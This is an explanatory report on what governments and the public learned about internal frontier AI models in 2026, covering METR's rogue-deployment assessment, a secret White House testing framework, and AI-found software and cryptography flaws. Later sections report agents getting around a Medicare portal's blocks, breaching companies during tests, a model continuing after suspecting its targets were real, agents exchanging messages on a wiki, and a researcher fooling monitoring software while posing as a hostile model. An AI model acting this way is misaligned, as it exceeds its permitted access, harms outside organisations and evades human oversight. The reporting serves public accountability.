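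OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level it promises safeguards during development as well. But its commitment to publish test results applies to major releases, so OpenAI could be managing a serious internal risk for months before the framework required it to tell the public. Anthropic's disclosure schedule doesn't depend on releases in the same way.

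Either company can rewrite its policy. SB 53 makes such promises slightly more binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can still remove a promise from the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The most informative account of internal models so far came from a voluntary project. For its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could set up a "rogue deployment" that ran without any human's knowledge or permission.

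METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that in February and March, the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Part of the evidence was that, when progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were noticeably worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

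METR also tested whether the companies would catch an agent that misbehaved. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't read the researcher's notes. METR says that monitors with access to those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so their plans would be much easier to spot.

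The public learned all this about seven weeks after the period METR studied, without having to wait for a product release. No law in California, New York or Europe gives the public as much information about internal models. METR argues that regular reviews of a whole company are more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release, and its reasoning applies to models that change every week.

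The *Progress Report* calls the project the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but METR wrote it partly to show its supporters what their money had achieved. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though some give it free use of their models. The companies had no right to approve the final text, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now. But they could have declined to take part, and xAI was not among the four companies.

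METR has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. This may also make outside checks more common.

### The White House's unpublished framework

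The US government has an arrangement for examining models before release, but has not published the rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws, had alarmed some officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

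Officials had until 1 August to finalize the AI framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August it met with selected companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

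The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Nobody seems to have reported its release by early December. In Pozen's terms, the framework is a shallow secret because people know it exists.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people who talked to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although one person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.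 Several officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, review the model. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

The government asks for models that are nearly ready to launch. In the example of the model used internally for six months, federal reviewers might therefore first see it in July, after staff had used it for five months. They might never see a model that the company didn't mean to release. The framework does seem to restrict internal use during the review, when the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit which employees can use it. But these restrictions would last only 30 days and begin only once the company had decided to launch.

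The White House declined to tell Axios why it was withholding the document, but the order suggests some possible reasons. It classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability and calls for rules to protect companies' intellectual property and confidential information. If the thresholds were public, a developer might adjust a model to score just below them, and foreign governments might learn which kinds of attack most worried American officials. These are decent reasons for withholding the thresholds and company data, but they don't explain why the government can't publish the rest, such as who carries out the reviews and what a company has to do. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not.

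Companies outside the meeting complained that they might have to decide whether to join a scheme without having read its rules, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out. Smaller developers also feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Developers of open-weight models were especially unsure how the framework would affect them, because it appears to leave them out. That could spare them some trouble or push their customers towards "government-approved" rivals. Leaving out open-weight models would also exclude the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

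Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* raised a similar concern about what companies and the government might be doing with harmful capabilities in secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could question its decisions. American allies worried because they didn't know whether they would count as "trusted partners" with early access to the models.

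Some critics thought the framework would control companies too much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, said it was voluntary in name only. Others think voluntary review is too weak, and a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would make it compulsory. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the framework's text. A company that depends on federal contracts might not feel free to refuse a review, whatever the order says about licensing.

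CAISI, the small federal centre that tests models before release, used to share findings about their capabilities, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Supporters hoped this would bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared the White House would alter or soften the centre's findings.

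## Case reports: capabilities that governments heard of before the public

In 2026 American officials learned of several powerful AI capabilities from the companies before any law required them to report. Anthropic privately demonstrated its Claude Mythos model to a committee chairman. The Trump administration knew enough about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch to ask for a say in who could use it. AI companies also privately warned the government of weaknesses in some of the encryption people use every day. The public learned of all three later or in less detail.

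### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its staff had been using the model for at least a month by then, and the public had known about it since the leak in March. The announcement came within weeks of the leak, as Dye's model predicts, though Anthropic may have planned to make it in April anyway.

Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to certain American banks and technology companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing. Mythos had found many serious flaws in popular operating systems and browsers. Anyone who finds such a flaw can repair it or exploit it, so Glasswing gave its members the kind of "adaptation buffer" that Delaney and Acharya had described a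 year earlier.

Financial authorities took the model seriously at once. In April the Federal Reserve held emergency discussions with the heads of important banks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked for a meeting with Anthropic through the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The Fed could at least question an American bank that had the model, but British banks were not on the list, so Bailey had to go to a foreign company.

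How much a bank lost by not having access to Mythos depends on where its flaws were. Banks without access are still protected quite well against flaws in shared software, such as widely used operating systems, because when Mythos finds one, the maker can send a repair to every user. They get hardly any protection against flaws in their own payment software, because it has no other users and nobody outside the bank will search it on the bank's behalf.

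Congress got its closest look at Mythos in June, when Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a closed demonstration of the model on a banking system, presumably a mock-up. According to The News International, Anthropic had the model find a weakness, use it to take money out of customers' accounts and then repair it. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino told Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet.

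By then he could have been reading about Mythos for more than two months, but he seems to have understood the announcement differently once he had watched the model take the money, so his earlier calm may not have been informed. He said that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. A legislator who has heard of a capability without understanding it hasn't meaningfully accepted it, so the date of a briefing is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

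Garbarino was alarmed but did not ask Anthropic to give the model up. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said. He praised President Trump's executive order on cyber threats from AI and backed a federal framework for AI regulation proposed by two other representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched another model, Claude Fable 5, in June, and customers then lost access to it for about 18 days. The News International reported in a late June headline that the Trump administration would probably "unblock" the model soon, which implies that the government, not Anthropic, was keeping it off the market.

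A headline is weak evidence, and this one gives no reason for the block. The obvious guess is fear of hacking, which was also behind the government's concern about Mythos. The legal basis is also unclear. Trump's order of 2 June expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, so if officials did block Fable 5, they either used another power or persuaded Anthropic to cooperate.

### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

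The US government intervened before the launch of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials wanted the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

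The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The officials mainly worried about what people with bad intentions could do with the model. Stan calls the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The government block on Fable 5 is consistent with that claim, because Anthropic had already launched that model.

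Altman told his staff that the arrangement was going to happen, so OpenAI had apparently decided to go along with it. Under the order of 2 June, the scheme was supposed to be voluntary, and in form this was only a request. But a company that accepts it hands over the decision about whom to sell to, which it would normally make itself. The idea of "trusted partners" reappeared in the unpublished framework the White House finalised in August.

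GPT-5.6 was hardly a secret, since the press had reported the request by 26 June, two days after the staff heard of it. But the public had no access to the model and didn't know who was on the list or why they had been chosen. Anyone refused access would also have had trouble finding out who was responsible. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing and could answer for the choice. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI could attribute the decision to the government, which could reply that it had only made a request.

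In *AI 2027*, the president acts against the leading company only after a whistleblower has alarmed the public. In June 2026, however, officials acted on GPT-5.6 before any public outcry. A government can evidently stop accepting a capability because of what it knows privately, at least when the remedy is a quiet request that is easy for it to make.

### The cryptography findings

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The two most common kinds are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, but nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, has therefore been issuing replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, since 2024. Switching to them is slow. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies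 to finish the switch by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

Before December, AI companies told the government that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request came some weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, writes that neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied the request, and that OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its own cryptography research even before receiving it.

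The public learned of the findings on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and warned of a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes both documents, neither of which named a company or identified the affected encryption.

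Eight companies backed the government that day. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, is two sentences long. It urges organisations to switch "as soon as possible" and does not mention any discovery. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the six signatories other than Anthropic and OpenAI had received briefings and were asking the government for more detail, which would mean that several of them called for a fast transition without fully knowing the reason.

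The laws in California, New York and Europe probably did not require the AI companies to announce what they had found, because a mathematical discovery is neither a model release nor an incident. The closest thing to a legal duty would have been to mention the discovery in a confidential summary of risks from internal use.

### The result that Anthropic did publish

Many people confused these findings with papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier, on Monday 30 November. The papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems faster than before. But the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys in actual use, it is far slower than existing methods, which are themselves impractical.

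This account comes from Anthropic's own post, which ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces. The company had tried and failed to turn the result into a practical threat. It still considered the two standards among the strongest available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices they use. Three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

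The NSA probably meant something else. An American official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times carried the story as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). In its guidance, the NSA also left the lattice standards unchanged and told people to adopt them, which would be odd if the discovery had weakened them. The NSA also referred to several companies, whereas the lattice papers came from one.

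The official would not say which companies had come forward. According to Faisal, the Financial Times attributed the unpublished findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has said whether the two companies found the same weakness. The NSA may know more than either company, because it has spent months using AI to check encryption standards and has not released the results, as Cornelißen reports.

### Conflicting messages

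The NSA's warning of a "significant threat" and the joint statement's reassurance can both be true. The NSA said that adversaries were already recording encrypted messages to read once a method became available. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year may therefore matter a great deal for information that must stay secret until 2040.

Headlines conflicted. Tangermann (2026) titled his article *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but the agency's guidance does not say that any algorithm has been broken. On the same day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though he opened the article by saying that AI models were getting closer to doing so.

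People with some claim to inside knowledge also disagreed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critique by a privacy and security researcher, collects their statements. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, that the matter was serious and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken". Sources in Sabah's account, by contrast, saw no urgent risk to the common RSA-2048 standard. None of these claims has been officially confirmed.

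Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual way. They may call a cipher broken if any attack beats the expected difficulty, however slow that attack still is. In a hypothetical case, breaking a key should take 2^128 steps, and someone finds a way to do it in 2^110. For a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, the discovery would cut the time needed from about 11 trillion years to about 41 million. A specialist could reasonably call that cipher broken even if a bank reasonably kept using it while preparing a replacement. Schneier's source and the joint statement could therefore both be right.

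Late on 3 December, NIST said that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their move to those standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Soghoian points out that the statement named no algorithm, did not seem to address the private findings and was not linked from NIST's home page or news pages. The best official source of technical information was therefore the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

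Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could be cut off from further information if they spoke. Their silence does not mean acceptance, since speaking could exclude them from what may be the most important event of their careers. Other cryptographers kept quiet because they had no information to assess.

Investors reacted before they had the details. Cybersecurity shares rose and cryptocurrency prices swung sharply, according to Sabah. Investors had a specific reason to reprice cryptocurrencies, which use some of the encryption methods that the NSA told its operators to remove. But the rumours had been circulating for days, so the warning can't have caused all of the swings.

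### Who learned what, and when

| Capability | Inside the company | Selected outsiders | US government | Public | Still hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | A month or more before the April announcement | Test customers by March, Glasswing members from April | The Federal Reserve by April, Garbarino's demonstration in June | Its existence in March, test results in April | The model itself, during the restricted period |
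| GPT-5.6 | Staff heard of the government's request on 24 June | Approved partners, during the preview | Before 24 June | News of the request by 26 June | The partners' names and the reasons for choosing them |
| Cryptography findings | Before the companies told the government | Large technology companies by early December | Apparently weeks before the warning | In outline on 2 December | The affected algorithms, the findings and who made them |

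### Time to repair

A short period of restricted access suited Mythos because its main output was a list of software flaws, which a program's maker can often repair within weeks. Customers may still be slow to install the repair. In 2017, many organisations were attacked because they had not installed the patch for EternalBlue.

Changing the encryption of the whole internet takes years, so a few weeks of secrecy could not have been enough. Even a fast change would protect only data sent afterwards. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records abroad in 2026, and the records should stay private for 30 years. If someone copies them on the way and can decrypt them in 2036, they are exposed 20 years too early, even if the hospital changes its encryption in 2027.

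The public warning probably did more good than the private briefings that preceded it. Two computers can use a new encryption method only if both support it, so a website gains little from changing before browsers do. The eight signatories include the largest cloud providers and makers of browsers, phones and operating systems. By committing publicly on the same day, they gave everyone else reason to expect that the other end of a connection would support the new method. Chwe's account of common knowledge predicts this advantage of a public announcement over separate private ones.

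In early signs of movement, Cloudflare has brought its own target forward to 2027 and the networking company Tailscale has begun to change over, Cornelißen reports. Google had already shortened its recommended deadline to 2029 in March, according to *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026), so the industry was hurrying before anyone outside knew of the new findings.

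Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, thought the process had worked. "The labs disclosed responsibly, and the U.S. government moved fast," he said in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. He also wanted AI companies to guard their models like national security assets. A method for defeating encryption is worth stealing, and the companies that hold it have had trouble with hackers this year. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue suggests moving such a secret to the government would not remove the danger.

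Secrecy also gains time only until someone else makes the same discovery. If there is a 10% chance each month that a hostile government or a criminal group does so, the chance is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably high if OpenAI and Anthropic independently found the same weakness within a short time of each other. The joint statement predicts that such AI capabilities will spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

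The NSA would gain only a limited amount from a pause in research, because even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the request, their foreign competitors would carry on. A pause would also delay reassuring results. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers made a family of possible replacements look safer, and it is hard to know which replacement to trust unless researchers keep attacking them.

### The price of telling only some people

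The warning of 2 December applied Pozen's remedy for deep secrets by revealing that there were discoveries but not what they were. People immediately began to speculate about the rest. They had previously discussed whether there was a discovery at all, but now they discussed which algorithm to abandon, and many had to make that decision for an employer.

The government had a sensible reason to be vague, because naming the weakened algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But useful advice gives away some of the same information. The NSA had to list the methods that its operators should remove, and Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known library of encryption software, used the list to infer that the undisclosed discovery affects widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. He may be wrong, since none of the listed methods had been approved for the operators' systems and the agency could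 have been enforcing an old rule. If he is right, the vagueness kept ordinary administrators guessing for longer than experts, including the experts that capable attackers employ.

Upgrading in a hurry is also risky, because a mistake can take important systems offline. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the one before the year 2000, when companies had to correct how their computers stored dates, but without the years of planning and testing. An organisation that knew which of its algorithms was weak could replace that one first and take its time over the others. Otherwise it has to treat them all as urgent, unless it believes the reassurances and treats none of them as urgent.

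Some protections are built into equipment that stays in use for decades. The NSA warned that organisations that buy such equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace it at great cost. Sabin's summary almost reversed the warning, describing a risk in buying systems with stronger safeguards. That was surely a slip, but a purchasing manager who read only that article might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

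Selective disclosure also gave some companies an advantage over others. Glasswing members could search their own software months before their competitors could. Companies briefed on the cryptography findings could plan for them, while a small software firm had to rely on posts by Prince and Schneier. Anyone who knew that the NSA was about to issue its warning also knew that cryptocurrency prices would probably move. Each additional briefing increased the number of people who could trade on that information, though there is no sign that anyone did.

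The joint statement promises providers of critical infrastructure the information they need, and says the administration is substantially increasing its contact with them, both individually and as a group. This should help power companies and banks, but it also means more people will know things the public doesn't, which by Pozen's reasoning makes a leak more likely.

### Whether the alarm is advertising

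A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising the model's abilities. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and more money was at stake in 2026, when Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public in a huge offering. A demonstration that shakes a committee chairman is excellent publicity, and Anthropic chose the task, ran the model and decided who attended.

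Some of the evidence for Mythos's capabilities doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. At least one of the flaws it found, which had gone unnoticed for 17 years, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so outsiders can confirm that it was real. In independent tests earlier in the year, METR had also found the leading companies' internal models very capable at software work. Neither fact proves that Mythos could steal from a bank, but together they make it hard to dismiss the claims about the model as marketing.

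The lattice papers are the best test of Anthropic's honesty about cryptography, because independent experts could read them. Before publishing, the company gave drafts to outside cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group found that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic's own description had also played down the result's practical importance, and the exaggeration came mostly from rumours. The announcement still annoyed some security experts, and a company does get attention by saying that its unreleased models have made progress against encryption, even if it words the rest of the announcement carefully.

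Nobody outside the companies and the government has been able to check the private findings. The agencies assessed them with the companies that had reported them, so the official judgement was not fully independent. However, the NSA reportedly asked two of its most useful sources of such research to stop, which is some evidence for the findings. An agency would have little reason to do that for a publicity stunt, and a pause in research brings the companies no customers.

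But the NSA also has its own interests. It had been urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption for years, and news of an AI discovery is a convenient way to hurry those that have delayed. Joyce's description of the issue as a strategic priority rather than an emergency is consistent with that motive, as is the joint statement, which mainly advises organisations to do sooner what the government already wanted done. However, Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". If the agency raised a false alarm to meet a deadline, people would also be less likely to believe its next warning.

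Soghoian suggests that the NSA may have known of the weaknesses for years and used them to read other people's messages. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The question matters for judging the AI companies, because if the agency already knew, their disclosure removed the government's reason for keeping an old capability secret rather than giving it a new one. He thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is supposed to weigh whether to keep such weaknesses secret, probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, and he wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

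## Case reports: facts that came out late or through employees and the press

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves told the government about weaknesses in encryption, but AI companies were slower to report what their agents had done. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computers during tests and training, and some of the victims heard about it only months later. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a reporter they doubted that their companies' newest models could be released safely.

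### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching what Australia spends on medicine. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around this and opened non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

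Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages through parliament on 23 November. They are the best evidence of who knew about the breach and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in date order. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

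The Australians heard about the breach 84 days after it happened by the usual count, which uses the US date for the breach and the Australian date for when they heard. Using either country's dates for both gives 83. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to notice the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling them. Only the delay after discovery was secrecy. Legal reporting deadlines usually run from the day of discovery, so they would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice.

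The news then moved slowly through the Australian government. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September its staff confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency), and took the portal offline. Gallagher's advisers heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The public did not learn of the breach until 24 September, 98 days after it happened, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York.

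Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI, which had taken weeks to tell the government about the breach, might publish first. The company had just disclosed six other incidents, and one of Gallagher's staff wanted to know whether it would report this one too. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

The officials were still checking their logs, and they may not have wanted questions before they had answers. They can't have been trying to protect the portal from copycats, because it was already offline by then. One adviser suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Albanese's office had known for only five days, but reporters also asked about the timing because he was in New York to urge the United Nations to rein in AI, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack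 reveal all in the timing*.

### Who spoke first

News of the attack on Hugging Face came out much faster because the company detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI did. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the bureau declined to comment.

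OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had found three intrusions by the next day, and told the victims on 27 July. It told the public on 30 July. The earliest intrusion happened in April, at least 91 days before the public disclosure, but Anthropic had known about it for only about a week. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three victims had noticed nothing.

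Google knew about its case for much longer before the public did. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular, a security firm that had also worked on the other developers' tests. Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (Anews, 2026). It confirmed the intrusions on 18 September.

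Google says it contacted the companies its model had broken into. A spokesperson also said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Neither statement included a date, so some officials may have known for weeks before the public did.

Google argued that it did not need to announce the intrusions because they had done no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding its security flaws. The comparison is poor because a company that runs such a programme invites outsiders to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. Google had a better argument in its model's behaviour. Gemini stopped when it identified the targets as real, whereas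 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after it began to suspect this. Google's silence is a little puzzling, since this comparison was in its favour.

Dye's model offers one explanation for Google's silence. By September most of its rivals had admitted something, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether Google had anything to disclose, so by staying silent it could pass for a company with a clean record.

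OpenAI had also kept quiet about its agents leaving one another messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had written about it, and did not immediately say what it had known.

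On 16 September the company published new rules for reporting such incidents. According to the email from Gallagher's office, the company would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. If the twelve-business-day limit had applied from 12 August, the public would have heard about the Medicare breach by 28 August, almost two weeks before Services Australia got its email.

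| Intrusion | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim knew | Who told the public, and when | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | September | Australian government, 24 September | 98 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | The victim, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 3 to 5, or 8 to 10 for OpenAI's role |
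| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 24 July | By 27 July | The developer, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | No date published | The press, 18 September | 110 to 140 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | By June | Unknown | By June | Researchers and the press, early September | More than two months |

Anthropic was the only developer in the table to tell the public before anyone else did, and it investigated only because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular warned Google within days of Anthropic's warning to its testing partner, so that warning may have been part of the same chain of events. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, most of these cases might still be unknown.

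The searches have missed some incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth intrusion, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so the table covers a small and probably unrepresentative share of these incidents.

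### What the Australians objected to

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said his colleagues had also thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff. Asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, he conceded that it should have, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

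Australian politicians objected to both the breach and OpenAI's delay in reporting it, though the government seems to have minded the delay more than the damage. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Albanese had said much the same about the intrusion, and that OpenAI took "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that Albanese singled out the delay when he phoned Altman to express "extreme concern".

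Emphasising the delay let ministers say less about their own security. The agent had got into an outdated system, and the government's defences hadn't detected it. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

Early official statements also understated the scale of the affair. Marles had said the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared entirely normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state sites.

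News reports of the hearing mention no complaint about OpenAI having an unreleased model. The committee wanted the company to control its models and to disclose any misbehavior quickly. That is close to tacit, conditional acceptance of internal models. But Australia has little power over what an American company trains in the United States, and its government wants American AI companies to invest in the country.

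The pressure shortened the delay. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon said the company now monitored training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. These changes address delays in both noticing breaches and disclosing them. Searching old runs is far more expensive, and OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search those going back to November 2025.

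### Results from models nobody else could use

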